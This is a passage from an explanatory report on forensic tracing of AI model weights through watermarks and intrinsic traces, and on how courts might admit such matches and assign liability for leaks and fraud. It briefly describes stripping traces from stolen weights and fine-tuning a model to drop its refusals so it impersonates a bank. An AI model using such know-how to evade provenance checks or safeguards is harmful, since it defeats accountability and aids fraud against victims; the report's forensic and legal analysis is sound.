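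The largest gap in the argument is the step from the starting values to the training, because a company could generate the starting values on one machine and train the model on thousands of others. Unemployment Labs acknowledges that its evidence suggests but does not prove that the models were trained on Blackwell chips, yet in one of its main findings it says the models read as "Blackwell-trained". Its estimate that each training run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips depends on the same unproven step. Owen notes that TechCrunch went further and reported that the companies had trained the models on the restricted chips.

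The report also states that it can't show where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke export rules. Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, and a chip leaves the same pattern wherever it runs.

DePue published scripts and selected rows of weights for five models, so others can repeat the comparisons. Jones had not repeated them, and notes that publishing code is not independent replication. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, was already facing a related allegation. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips. Moonshot disputed the documents two days before Unemployment Labs published its findings, so it was not responding to those findings. The documents would not corroborate the findings about Kimi K3 anyway, because the model's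 pattern matches the GB200 or GB300, not the B300.

The same traces could help prove lineage. Unemployment Labs found that Kimi K3.1-Pro started from the same seed as Kimi K3, and suggests that K3.1-Pro may be K3 with further training. If Alder had recorded its seed, software and chips, an expert could regenerate Alder's starting values and look for them in Elm's file, without needing Alder's finished weights.

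If the seed was a popular one, Elm could reasonably answer that it had chosen the same seed independently. Programmers often pick a memorable number such as 42, and two developers who used the same seed, software, model design and type of chip could start with identical weights without any copying. A shared seed would also undermine the test by Zhu and colleagues, which assumes that the random starts were independent. Elm might be able to show from its training logs that it had used the common seed itself. Alder's expert could then check whether the two models' finished weights were much closer than a shared start would explain.

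Alder can avoid the problem by choosing a long random seed and depositing a dated record of it. This would make the intrinsic trace much like a watermark, without reducing the model's performance. A long seed would also be harder to find, because Unemployment Labs could recover the Chinese companies' seeds only when they fell within a range it could search. A thief could still overwrite the rows for unused words, which would remove the clearest traces and leave only the faint ones.

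### A Beijing court compares two models

At least one court has decided a case by comparing two models directly. Douyin, part of the ByteDance group that lost to Meishe, had trained a model to turn users' photos and videos into animated characters in real time, using artists' drawings and matching pictures of real people. Yiruike, which operated the selfie app B612, later launched a similar effect. Douyin sued, alleging that Yiruike's model was highly similar to its own in both architecture and parameters (weights).

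National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court found Douyin's and Yiruike's models nearly identical in their architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across an image to pick out features such as edges. Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences. On March 31, 2025, the court upheld the lower court's judgment for Douyin, finding that Yiruike had directly used Douyin's architecture and parameters without permission.

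Matching architecture is weak evidence of copying because many developers use the same published architectures. Matching weights are much stronger evidence, because two developers who trained the same architecture on the same pictures would normally end up with different weights. National Law Review's account doesn't suggest that the court asked for an error rate. The court would have had little need for one if the weights in the two files were nearly identical.

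Once Douyin had shown the similarity, Yiruike had to explain it. This resembles the stage in an American copyright case when a defendant has to produce evidence of independent creation. The demand was fair because Yiruike was best placed to produce training records, earlier versions of its model, or an expert who could point out differences. It would be less fair if a claimant had shown only a correlation like the one in the Pangu dispute, which an honest developer might struggle to explain.

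The court refused copyright protection for Douyin's model but ruled for the company under Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general rule requiring businesses to compete honestly. Article 2 let the court protect Douyin's investment and competitive advantage without identifying any human expression in the weights. The court found unfair competition because Douyin had spent heavily on developing the model, the model brought it revenue and users, and taking it violated the accepted business ethics of the AI industry.

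This lets developers in China avoid the question of whether weights are copyrightable, but it may not work elsewhere. In the United States, an unfair competition claim based on copying could meet the same objection that defeated Genius. Even in China, the ruling may not reach other kinds of misuse, because it concerned a rival that had launched a competing product. A criminal who uses a leaked model to write scam messages is not competing with its developer, and the developer's lost advantage is different from the harm to the victims.

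### Inferring contents from outputs

Douyin's case involved the models themselves, but courts have also drawn conclusions from a model's output. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, the German music rights society, in its case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple prompts.

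OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular training texts and only reflect what they have learned from the data as a whole. The judges compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's answers and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. They therefore held that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form, without requiring anyone to locate the words in particular weights. The court treated both storing the lyrics in the model and reproducing them in answers as copying. Its judgment was open to appeal.

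When Munich judges decided GEMA's case against the music generator Suno on July 31, 2026, they again inferred what a model contained from its outputs. This inference requires more care with music than with lyrics, because unrelated songs often share chord sequences and short melodies, while a long passage of identical words is less likely to be a coincidence.

These cases concern what a model was trained on rather than where it came from. If Alder's and Elm's chatbots both recite the same famous song, both companies probably trained on text from the internet. The reasoning would help Alder more if Elm's chatbot recited a story that Alder's engineers had written as a secret mark and never published. A match by chance would be just as unlikely, and the story could not have come from a public website. Elm might still have trained its chatbot on answers from Alder's chatbot that included the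 story.

Similarity in ordinary answers is weaker evidence than recitation. *DistDNA* (2026) presents a method for identifying a model by comparing its responses to ordinary questions with those of known models. It warns that claims about copied weights or shared ancestry need other evidence. One danger is that the true source may not be among the known models. If Elm's model came from an unlisted developer, the closest match might be Alder's, much as a witness may pick the most similar face from a line-up that doesn't include the culprit. *DistDNA* recommends comparing the weights or finding supporting documents before acting on a match, and giving the accused a way to contest it.

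### What a planted mark adds

When an expert can examine both models, a planted mark may add little to the proof that one came from the other. The test by Zhu and colleagues gives a calculable chance of error, and it worked after far more training than most watermark experiments include. It has no secret key to leak, and it makes framing someone harder. A person who stole Alder's key could plant Alder's mark in an unrelated model, but would have to copy large parts of Alder's weights to give that model Alder's pattern of hidden units.

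Comparing two models can show that they are related, but usually not which came first. A dated hash of Alder's finished model would help establish the order, whether or not the model contains a watermark.

A mark is more useful if Alder built its model from a public one. Elm could have started from the same public model instead of copying Alder's, and its weights would still resemble Alder's, but Alder's mark would appear only in Alder's version and its descendants. An expert could subtract the public weights from both models and compare what remains. But if Alder had made only small changes, or Elm had made large ones, there might be little left to compare, and a mark designed to survive training could be easier to find.

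A mark can also reduce what Alder has to disclose. To compare the models, an expert needs Alder's complete weights, which may be its most valuable secret, while a detector like Uchida's needs only the key and Elm's file. If Elm won't hand over its weights, Alder can use secret questions to get more specific evidence from the chatbot than a general similarity in style.

The biggest difference is in identifying whose copy leaked. Birch, Cedar and Dogwood received the same model, so a comparison would link Elm's file to all three copies equally well. At delivery, only the recipient marks distinguish them. If Cedar later fine-tuned its copy on its own documents, the changes would form an intrinsic trace. Finding the same changes in Elm's file would point to Cedar even if someone had removed the recipient mark. But Alder would need Cedar's fine-tuned version for comparison, and Cedar would have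 little reason to keep it unless its licence required it to.

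## Would a match be admitted, and would it meet the standard of proof?

Suppose Alder's expert has found Alder's mark in Elm's weights. A judge first decides whether to admit the result as evidence. The jury, or the judge in a trial without one, then decides how much it proves. Many courts would probably admit a carefully prepared match. How much it proved would depend on how many models Alder had searched, how reliably people had handled the files and keys, and what other evidence there was.

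### Admission in the United States

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in federal courts. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, the party calling an expert must show that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case.

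An amendment in December 2023 added the words "more likely than not". *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the drafting committee's reporter, explains that the change rejected some judges' practice of admitting doubtful methods and leaving jurors to discount them. Alder would therefore have to persuade the judge that its detector was reliable before a jury heard the result. The same test applies in criminal trials, because it concerns the expert's method and not the defendant's guilt.

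Judges usually start assessing a method's reliability with five factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. They consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether scientists have reviewed and published it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists accept it. A method can fall short on one factor and still be admissible.

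A detector that reads bits from weights is easy to test with random keys and unrelated models, but the tests should also resemble the case. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal rules, makes the second point in a draft note on AI evidence. Tests on small image classifiers would be weak evidence of whether a language model's mark should have survived months of fine-tuning. This mismatch matters more when Alder relies on a faint or missing mark than when it has a clear match, because fine-tuning is far more likely to damage a mark than to create one.

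Most marking methods discussed here are public. Alder might prefer a secret variant, but that would be harder to defend, and Alder can publish the method while keeping the key secret. Publication doesn't guarantee independent scrutiny. In a New York case about software that calculates the strength of DNA evidence, an expert who considered the software reliable had peer-reviewed its inventor's paper. The expert had also written papers with the inventor and the inventor's wife, according to the opinion on FindLaw.

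The error rate has two parts, coincidental matches and human mistakes. Alder's expert can calculate the chance of a coincidental match if the key is random. Nobody has measured how often people test the wrong file or look up the wrong key, but these mistakes are probably much more common than a coincidental match to a long mark.

Few experts would dispute that a random key, fixed in advance, will almost never match 56 of 64 bits in an unrelated model. They disagree about whether marks can survive deliberate removal, but that is little reason to exclude a mark that did survive. Expert acceptance of a method matters more in New York and some other states, where it is still the main test for new scientific methods.

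A judge applying these factors would probably admit a 56-bit match with a registered key. Alder would have more difficulty getting a recipient code admitted if it had read the code only through Elm's chatbot, because the researchers who tested such a code did not try their detector on other developers' models.

Alder must also show that the expert tested the right file. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what a party says it is. An officer's testimony and a hash of the file taken on the day of the seizure would normally be enough. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules stresses that this threshold is much lower than the one for reliability. Alder could therefore meet it by proving that the detector printed "56 out of 64", but would still have to show that the detector works.

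### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on a program. It is less clear whether it applies when a party offers the program's output without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the program but can't explain the result. In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707, which would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert.

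A few public commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, argued that parties were already using such evidence, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters considered "machine-generated" too broad. In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence and added that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system. A court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances.

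The committee then decided not to publish the revised draft for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule was necessary, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. As of early December 2026, Rule 707 is a draft with no legal force.

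Its absence makes little difference to Alder, which would need an expert to explain a weight watermark anyway. The draft might not cover Uchida's detector. It defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, and the detector only multiplies and adds numbers. A lawyer could still argue that declaring a match is a decision.

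The draft note is still a useful checklist for Alder. It recommends considering whether independent evaluators have examined a system, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether the opposing side has enough information to challenge it. A developer who refused to let Elm's expert run the detector would fall short on all three.

The committee has also prepared a working draft, Rule 901(c), for claims that someone used generative AI to fabricate evidence. The party making the claim would first have to offer enough evidence to support it. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The draft wouldn't cover a key fitted to Elm's weights, because fitting one doesn't require generative AI, but a court could sensibly follow the same two steps. Elm might point out that Alder had no dated commitment, and Alder would then have to prove that its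 key existed before Elm's model did.

### Dutch and Canadian courts

Dutch judges use criteria from *Schoenmaker*, a 1998 Supreme Court case about a shoemaker's expert evidence. They consider the expert's profession, training and experience; whether that expertise covers the subject; what method the expert used; how reliable the method is; and whether the expert could apply it competently. The *Daubert* factors mostly fall under the method's reliability.

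Expertise could cause more trouble, because watermark examination is not an established profession. A machine-learning researcher may understand the detector but know little about preserving a seized server, while a police examiner may have the opposite problem. A court might need to hear from both.

Dutch courts have also become more sceptical of forensic evidence since the Schiedam Park murder case, in which judges convicted an innocent man. They may want to verify each step that led to an expert's conclusion, which is easy if a court-appointed expert can inspect the detector's code and key, but almost impossible if Alder supplies only a result.

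In Canada, the Supreme Court's *R. v. Mohan* (1994) requires expert evidence to be relevant, necessary, given by a qualified expert and not barred by any other rule of evidence. Necessity is easy to show, since a judge cannot detect a watermark just by looking at the weights. In *White Burgess* (2015), the court added that experts must be able and willing to give fair, objective and non-partisan evidence. Working for Alder would not automatically disqualify an engineer, but one who had designed the watermark would have a professional interest in its success, so Alder would be wiser to call someone else.

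Ontario may soon add rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported on November 3 that the province's Civil Rules Committee had drafted them and that the text was due that month. As with the American draft, their effect on watermark detectors would depend on how they define AI.

### A standard for marking neural networks

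Standards for watermarks are weaker than those for DNA. SWGDAM, an American scientific working group, publishes guidelines for reporting the strength of DNA matches. Judges can also consult the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence* (2025), part of a manual on scientific evidence. A 2004 international standard described good practice for testing watermarks in films and pictures, but it set no passing scores and was not meant for forensic work.

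The closest equivalent for AI models is a specification on neural network traceability that MPAI issued in May 2026. It tests three methods. The first writes bits across a layer, as Uchida and colleagues did. The second uses secret pictures with random labels, as Adi and colleagues did. The third stores a list of weights from secret positions, then checks how closely the suspect model's weights in those positions correlate with the list. The developer can change the chosen weights to make a watermark, or leave them unchanged and use them as an intrinsic trace.

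For each method, MPAI measures how much marking harms the model, how much computing it requires, and how well the mark survives changes. Uchida's method added about 17 per cent to the training time, and the secret pictures about 63 per cent. All the bits embedded by Uchida's method survived added noise, fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation, even when the changes ruined the model. With the third method, marking too many weights late in training nearly tripled one small model's errors.

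These measurements would help Alder choose a mark, but they leave out most of what a court needs. All the models process images, and none is a language model. There is no false positive rate, because the detectors were not run on unmarked models. The specification also leaves out cryptographic tools, so it doesn't cover dated commitments. It has no rules for preserving a seized file or qualifying an examiner.

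The third method counts a correlation as a match if it is significant at the 5 per cent level. About one unrelated model in 20 would pass this test by chance, so a scan of 2 million would produce about 100,000 false matches. The marked models in the main tests had correlations of at least 0.6, far above what chance would produce, so a much stricter threshold would still have detected them.

MPAI also appears to give the wrong threshold for a test in which a second mark overwrites the original. It gives 0.018 as the correlation needed for significance at the 5 per cent level, but with the 512 weights specified for these tests, the threshold should be about 0.07. The correlation between unrelated numbers would exceed 0.018 about a third of the time. Elsewhere, MPAI states that the secret-picture mark survived every level of noise, with more than 40 per cent of the labels correct, but the accompanying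 table shows only 8 and 9 per cent at the highest level.

Elm's lawyer could use these slips to embarrass an expert who relied heavily on the specification. Alder could reasonably cite the specification as a recognised way to measure how well a mark survives, but it would not help to show that a match was correct.

### What a small probability means

Once the judge has admitted the match, the expert can report how likely an unrelated model would be to match by chance. But the court needs to know how likely Elm's model is to be unrelated, given that it matched. Treating these two probabilities as the same is called the prosecutor's fallacy, a familiar mistake in DNA cases.

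If one person in a million has the DNA profile found at a crime scene, about 20 people in a country with 20 million adults will have it. With no other evidence, a man who matches has about a one in 20 chance of being the source, so it would be wrong to tell the jury that the chance of his innocence was one in a million.

In *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010), the US Supreme Court discussed a trial in which an expert had made this mistake. The expert put the chance of a random match at one in 3 million, then agreed with the prosecutor that this was also the chance that the DNA came from someone other than the defendant. The defendant had four brothers, who were much more likely to match than strangers. Chance matches can likewise cluster among models descended from the same public model.

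The correct calculation starts with the odds based on the other evidence and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which here compares the chance of a match in related and unrelated models:

odds after the match = odds before the match × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 9 mean a probability of 10 per cent. A likelihood ratio of 90 changes those odds to 90 to 9, or 10 to 1, which is a probability of about 91 per cent.

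Now suppose that Elm's model matches at least 44 bits of Alder's 64-bit mark. An unrelated model has about a one in 540 chance of scoring that high. If every descendant would reach 44, an assumption that favours Alder, the likelihood ratio is 540. Suppose also that other evidence already makes descent as likely as not, because Elm hired an engineer from Cedar and launched its chatbot a month after the leak. The match would then raise the odds of descent from even to 540 to 1, a probability of 99.8 per cent.

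If Alder had no suspect and scanned 2 million public models instead, it could expect about 3,700 to match at least 44 bits by chance. Even if the hits included one real descendant, a hit chosen at random would have only about a one in 3,700 chance of being it. The number of matching bits is the same as before, but no other evidence points to the model.

A large search can still be useful. If Alder had put a second mark in its model, with a separate random key, it could check the 3,700 hits for that mark. Only about seven unrelated models would pass both tests by chance, and an expert could compare the rest of those models' weights with Alder's. But presenting one hit in court as if it were the only model tested would be misleading, so Alder should disclose how many models it scanned, how many keys it tried and how many matches it found.

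A likelihood ratio of 540 is also too high for a model that only just passes. If the score was exactly 44, an expert should use the probability of that exact score. An unrelated model scores exactly 44 about once in 940 tries. If fine-tuning had flipped each bit with a probability of 30 per cent, a real descendant would score 44 about once in ten tries, giving a ratio of about 100. No other flip rate gives a much higher ratio. If tests showed that similar fine-tuning flips only 1 per cent of bits, a descendant would almost never score as low as 44. The result would then be strong evidence that the model was not a descendant, or at least not one fine-tuned in that way.

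### Partial marks

A damaged mark is like a partial DNA profile, which matches more people than a complete one does. If an expert can read only 20 bits, an unrelated model has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all of them. Such a match may be good evidence against a single suspect, but a scan of 2 million models would produce about two by chance.

The expert must decide which bits are readable without looking at the message they are supposed to contain. With Uchida's method, for example, the expert could ignore any bit whose sum is very close to zero. An expert who looked at the message first might dismiss mismatches as damage, and could turn a score of 44 out of 64 into a perfect 44 out of 44 by discarding the 20 wrong bits. The stated chance of a coincidence would fall from one in 540 to one in 17.6 trillion, although the evidence had not changed.

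A partial recipient mark can sometimes identify a copy, because an expert who already knows that the model came from Alder has to choose among only a few customers. Only the bits that differ between the customers' codes are useful. Suppose each bit has a 90 per cent chance of surviving correctly. Each bit that matches Cedar's code and not Birch's is then nine times as likely if the file was Cedar's as if it was Birch's. Three such bits give a ratio of 729. The expert must also count any bits that match Birch's code and not Cedar's, each of which divides the ratio by nine.

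Merged models resemble samples that contain several people's DNA. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in a review of DNA mixtures that people can misunderstand the strength and relevance of the evidence if its complications are poorly communicated. Alder's mark in a merged model suggests that some of Alder's weights went into it, but the harmful behaviour may have come from another model in the merge.

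### When people make mistakes

Coincidence is not a serious explanation for 56 matching bits, because a scan of 2 million unrelated models would have only about a one in 1,800 chance of producing even one such match. But the expert might have tested the wrong file. Alder's laboratory has copies of its own model, and if someone loaded one of them instead of Elm's, the detector would correctly report a match.

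German police made a similar mistake with DNA. For years they searched for an unknown woman, the "Phantom of Heilbronn", whose DNA had turned up at dozens of crime scenes. In 2009 they realised that the DNA belonged to a worker who had handled the cotton swabs before the police used them. The matches were real, and calculating how rare the profile was could not have revealed the contamination.

Let *c* be the chance of a coincidental match and *h* the chance that a mistake makes an unrelated model appear to match. Then, approximately,

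likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (*c* + *h*)

For a 56-bit mark, *c* is about 2.8 in 10 billion. If *h* is one in 1,000, the likelihood ratio can't exceed about 1,000, even with a million-bit mark. Reducing mistakes to one in 10,000 would raise the limit to about 10,000, so Alder would gain far more from better records than from a longer mark.

The table shows the probability that Elm's model descended from Alder's, given a 56-bit match. The chance of a coincidental match comes from the mathematics of the test. The prior odds and both error rates are assumptions, chosen to show how much they affect the result.

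| Odds before the match | Mistakes once in 1,000 cases | Mistakes once in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 to 9 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 to 99 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 to 999 | 50% | 91% |

Nobody knows how often watermark examinations are wrong. An independent laboratory could estimate the false-match rate by mixing unmarked models into its normal work without telling the examiners which they were. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 of these tests with no false matches.

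A second laboratory could repeat the examination on a separate copy of the seized file. This would catch many mistakes at the first laboratory, but not a label that the police had put on the wrong file before they made the copies. Comparing the models' hidden units would not expose that mistake either, because if the file was Alder's, the mark and the rest of the weights would match. Using two kinds of test protects well against coincidence, but much less against an error that affects both.

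### Civil and criminal standards

The usual civil standard corresponds to a probability just above 50 per cent. Courts generally refuse to put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt", though judges surveyed tend to choose 90 per cent or more. The comparison below uses an assumed 95 per cent for the criminal standard.

A 56-bit match would normally prove lineage to the civil standard if Alder already had even modest evidence against Elm. With prior odds of 1 to 99 and one mistake in 1,000 cases, the probability of lineage is 91 per cent. With prior odds of 1 to 999, it is almost exactly 50 per cent, so the result would depend on who had the burden of proof.

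At prior odds of 1 to 9, the match would meet the assumed criminal standard. At 1 to 99, it would meet it only at the lower error rate. If the match fell short, a prosecutor could reach the standard by adding purchase records, messages or a witness. Lineage would matter more if someone at Elm were prosecuted for stealing Alder's trade secrets than it would in the fraud trial, but the prosecutor would also have to prove what that person knew.

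An expert should not choose the prior odds, because judging the other evidence is the court's job. Courts also don't usually expect jurors to calculate with these odds. In *R v Adams* (1996), the English Court of Appeal criticised a defence expert's attempt to teach a jury to combine all the evidence with a formula. An expert can instead give the likelihood ratio, explain which mistakes it allows for, and show how the conclusion would change under different assumptions.

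The copy claim needs its own calculation. Suppose the court is sure that the model came from Alder and considers Birch, Cedar and Dogwood equally likely to have had the leaked file, so the odds for Cedar are 1 to 2. If Alder's records point to the wrong customer once in 1,000 cases, a clear match with Cedar's recipient mark raises the odds to about 500 to 1, or 99.8 per cent. With 100,000 customers and no other evidence, the same match would leave the odds at about 1 to 100. That assumes every mistake would point to Cedar. If mistakes were instead spread randomly among customers, any one customer would seldom be wrongly identified, and the match would be nearly as strong as it was with three. Alder would therefore have to explain what kinds of mistakes occurred in its records and how often.

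Even the 99.8 per cent figure ignores the possibility that the leak came from a duplicate of Cedar's file that Alder had kept. The duplicate has the same mark, so a match is equally likely whichever file was leaked, and the likelihood ratio is 1. If the court thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the leak came from the duplicate, the probability that it came from the file Cedar received could not exceed 90 per cent. Ninety per cent would meet the civil standard but not the assumed criminal one. A reliable record that Alder had deleted the duplicate before the leak would raise that limit, but more matching bits would not.

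## If weights are traced to a developer, who becomes answerable for the misuse?

A proved match does not make anyone liable by itself. A claimant or prosecutor must also show that a particular person broke a legal rule. In the bank fraud, a court could consider the liability of the person who sent the messages, whoever fine-tuned or hosted the model, whoever let Cedar's copy leak, and Alder. The match adds least to the case against the sender. Alder would be in the most awkward position, because its own engineers would be telling the victims that it built the model.

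### The people who used and changed the model

In the sender's fraud trial, the watermark might at most expose a lie, such as a claim to have personally trained the model for research into scams.

The match is more useful against someone who altered the model and passed it on. To convict that person of helping the fraud, a prosecutor would normally have to prove that the person knew what the buyers intended. Once the match has shown which model was altered, an expert can test both versions with the same requests. If Alder's original refuses to impersonate a bank and the altered version always complies, the difference suggests what the fine-tuning was for. Scam transcripts or an advertisement for the model would be stronger evidence, but a seller can delete those.

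A company that rents out servers or runs a sharing site usually doesn't know what its customers' files contain. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal content it stores for others if it doesn't know about the content, or if it acts quickly after finding out. If Alder notifies a host that a file carries its watermark, the host could lose that protection. But the host can't check the claim because it doesn't have the key, and a dishonest rival could falsely make the same claim about an unrelated model. A report from an independent examiner would give the host a better reason to act.

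### Two leaks and what followed

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who requested access and agreed to a noncommercial licence. About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the whole package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta had promised to approve applicants case by case. Meta did not deny the leak and said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process".

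Meta filed takedown requests as the leaked model spread to GitHub and Hugging Face. GitHub's notice to one user, quoted by Vice, described Meta's complaint as "copyright infringement or improper/unauthorized use". Including "improper/unauthorized use" was a sensible precaution, given the doubts about whether copyright covers weights. In June 2023 two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the company had assessed the risks of releasing the model. A month later Meta published its successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. Meta therefore faced public questions about the leak, while the person who posted the link stayed anonymous. If every researcher had received the same file, Meta could not have told from the leaked copy which of them had passed it on.

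The Mistral model leaked in January 2024 was watermarked. A user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files on Hugging Face on about January 28, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model", according to VentureBeat and The Decoder. His statement suggests a more deliberate leak than the inadvertent disclosure that Xu and colleagues describe, and the difference would matter in a lawsuit over breach of confidence.

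Mensch did not explain what kind of watermark Mistral used or whether it had helped find the customer. If only one customer had that version, Mistral would not have needed a mark to identify it. The case shows that a leading developer thought it worth marking the copies it gave early customers, but it is not evidence that the mark worked.

Mensch also seems to have commented on the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". The files were still online when VentureBeat published its report. Mistral had little to gain from suing because the model was already out of date and the obvious defendant was one of its first customers. A young company that sues a customer may frighten off the others, a risk that a film studio doesn't face when it sues an awards voter.

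### Suing whoever let the file out

Alder has three main claims if it decides to pursue the leak. The simplest is for breach of contract, because Cedar signed a licence. The recipient mark would help prove that Cedar broke a promise to keep the file on named machines.

Compensating the bank's customers is harder, because they have no contract with Cedar and contract damages compensate Alder only for its own losses, such as licence fees it can no longer charge. Alder could ask for an indemnity, a promise that Cedar will reimburse it if victims of a leaked copy sue. But many software licences cap what either side can owe, and a careful customer would insist that the cap apply to leaks.

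Trade secret law applies even to people who signed no agreement. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets an owner sue anyone who acquires a secret by improper means, or who discloses or uses it knowing, or having reason to know, that it came from theft or a breach of confidence. That covers an employee who uploads Cedar's file. It might also cover Elm, if Elm downloaded the model in the first days after the leak, when people were openly discussing its origin. A hidden watermark could not have warned Elm, but Elm would find it hard to claim ignorance after receiving a letter from Alder with the test results.

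This claim gets weaker as the file spreads. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court threw out an injunction against a man who had reposted a program for decrypting DVDs, because so many people had copied the program by then that its information was probably no longer secret. Whoever first leaks a model can still owe damages for destroying the secret, but someone who downloads it a year later may owe nothing. Alder therefore needs to find the leak quickly, and a mark that takes experts months to read will be of little use for that.

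Under computer crime law, a leaker's liability depends on how they got the file. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a number plate in a database he was entitled to use for work. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the federal hacking statute, because it does not cover people who misuse information they are allowed to obtain. By that reasoning, an intruder who breaks into Cedar's network commits an offence, but an employee who uploads a model they were authorised to open does not, at least under that statute. Cedar would need access logs to establish which had happened.

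### Open models that hide their ancestry

If Alder had published its weights, there would be no leaker to find. Most people who build on an open model name it, because the name attracts users. A watermark is useful mainly when someone hides which model they built on, as the Llama3-V team did, or when nobody has kept a record of it.

Poor records are probably the more common problem. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and Stemler and Fordyce argue in *Mitigating AI Supply Chain Risk Through Model Origin Visibility* that routine development often obscures where they came from. Companies that download open models rarely record the changes they make, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). Cisco's toolkit looks for intrinsic traces by comparing two models' designs, token vocabularies and weights.

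Cisco and the company VAIL then tested whether they could still identify a model's origins after another company had retrained and renamed it. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied Nvidia's Nemotron models. Nvidia publicly documents that it built some from Alibaba's Qwen models, some from Meta's Llama models and some from its own weights, so the researchers knew the right answers in advance.

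Cisco and VAIL each ranked every model in a catalogue by its similarity to each Nemotron model and counted how many of the closest were Qwen models. Cisco compared weights and looked at the 15 closest of 184 models. VAIL compared behaviour and looked at the 100 closest of 1,159.

| Weights that Nvidia started from | Qwen share of closest models, by weights: average (range) | Qwen share of closest models, by behaviour: average (range) |
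|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama | 0% (0–0%) | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

The averages fall in the expected order under both methods, and random shuffles of the labels almost never produced an order as clear. But the ranges weaken the case for accusing a particular company. When models were compared by weights, those built from Qwen and those built from Nvidia's own weights had the same range. When they were compared by behaviour, at least one model with documented Qwen ancestry had no Qwen model among its 100 closest. A count of neighbours can therefore show that a group of models has Qwen ancestry, but not that a given model does.

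Comparing a suspect model directly with its alleged parent, as Zhu and colleagues did, is a much better test, but the examiner has to know which parent to try. Chang and colleagues note that shared training data or training on the same model's output can also make two models alike, and that Nvidia has trained on text written by Qwen models. They treat similarity as a reason to investigate, and require documents, a check of the saved model files or an authoritative outside analysis before concluding that one model descends from another. Their study covered only ancestry that Nvidia had disclosed, so it gives no estimate of how many developers hide theirs.

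Suppose Alder's open model carried a watermark and an examiner found it in a model with no stated parent. Alder's obvious recourse would be to enforce its licence. According to Henderson and Lemley, developers' terms typically ban uses such as building competing models and spreading disinformation, and users regularly break them. Such terms may not bind strangers, and Alder would also have trouble proving a loss. It gave the model away, so it can't claim lost sales revenue, and any money a fraudster stole belonged to someone else. A court order to stop using the model would be more useful, but someone who already ignores the criminal law is unlikely to obey it.

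California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to include licence terms that make licensees preserve the generator's ability to label its output. A provider that learns that a licensee has disabled the labels must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A weight watermark could start the 96-hour period by showing that a generator of unlabelled deepfakes descends from a licensed model, but revoking the licence would not delete the model file.

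Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. They argue that broad private terms can discourage honest research and limit competition, and they accept that refusing to enforce those terms would leave developers with fewer tools against misuse. Their position is persuasive for serious harms, because a statute against fraud binds everyone, including people who never saw a licence, and the state can enforce it when the developer chooses not to act.

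### Negligence claims against the developer

The bank's customers may find that the sender has spent their money and the leaker has none, which leaves Alder as the defendant most able to pay. To win a negligence claim against Alder, the customers would have to prove that it owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. The watermark shows only that the model came from Alder, so they would need other evidence for each of these points.

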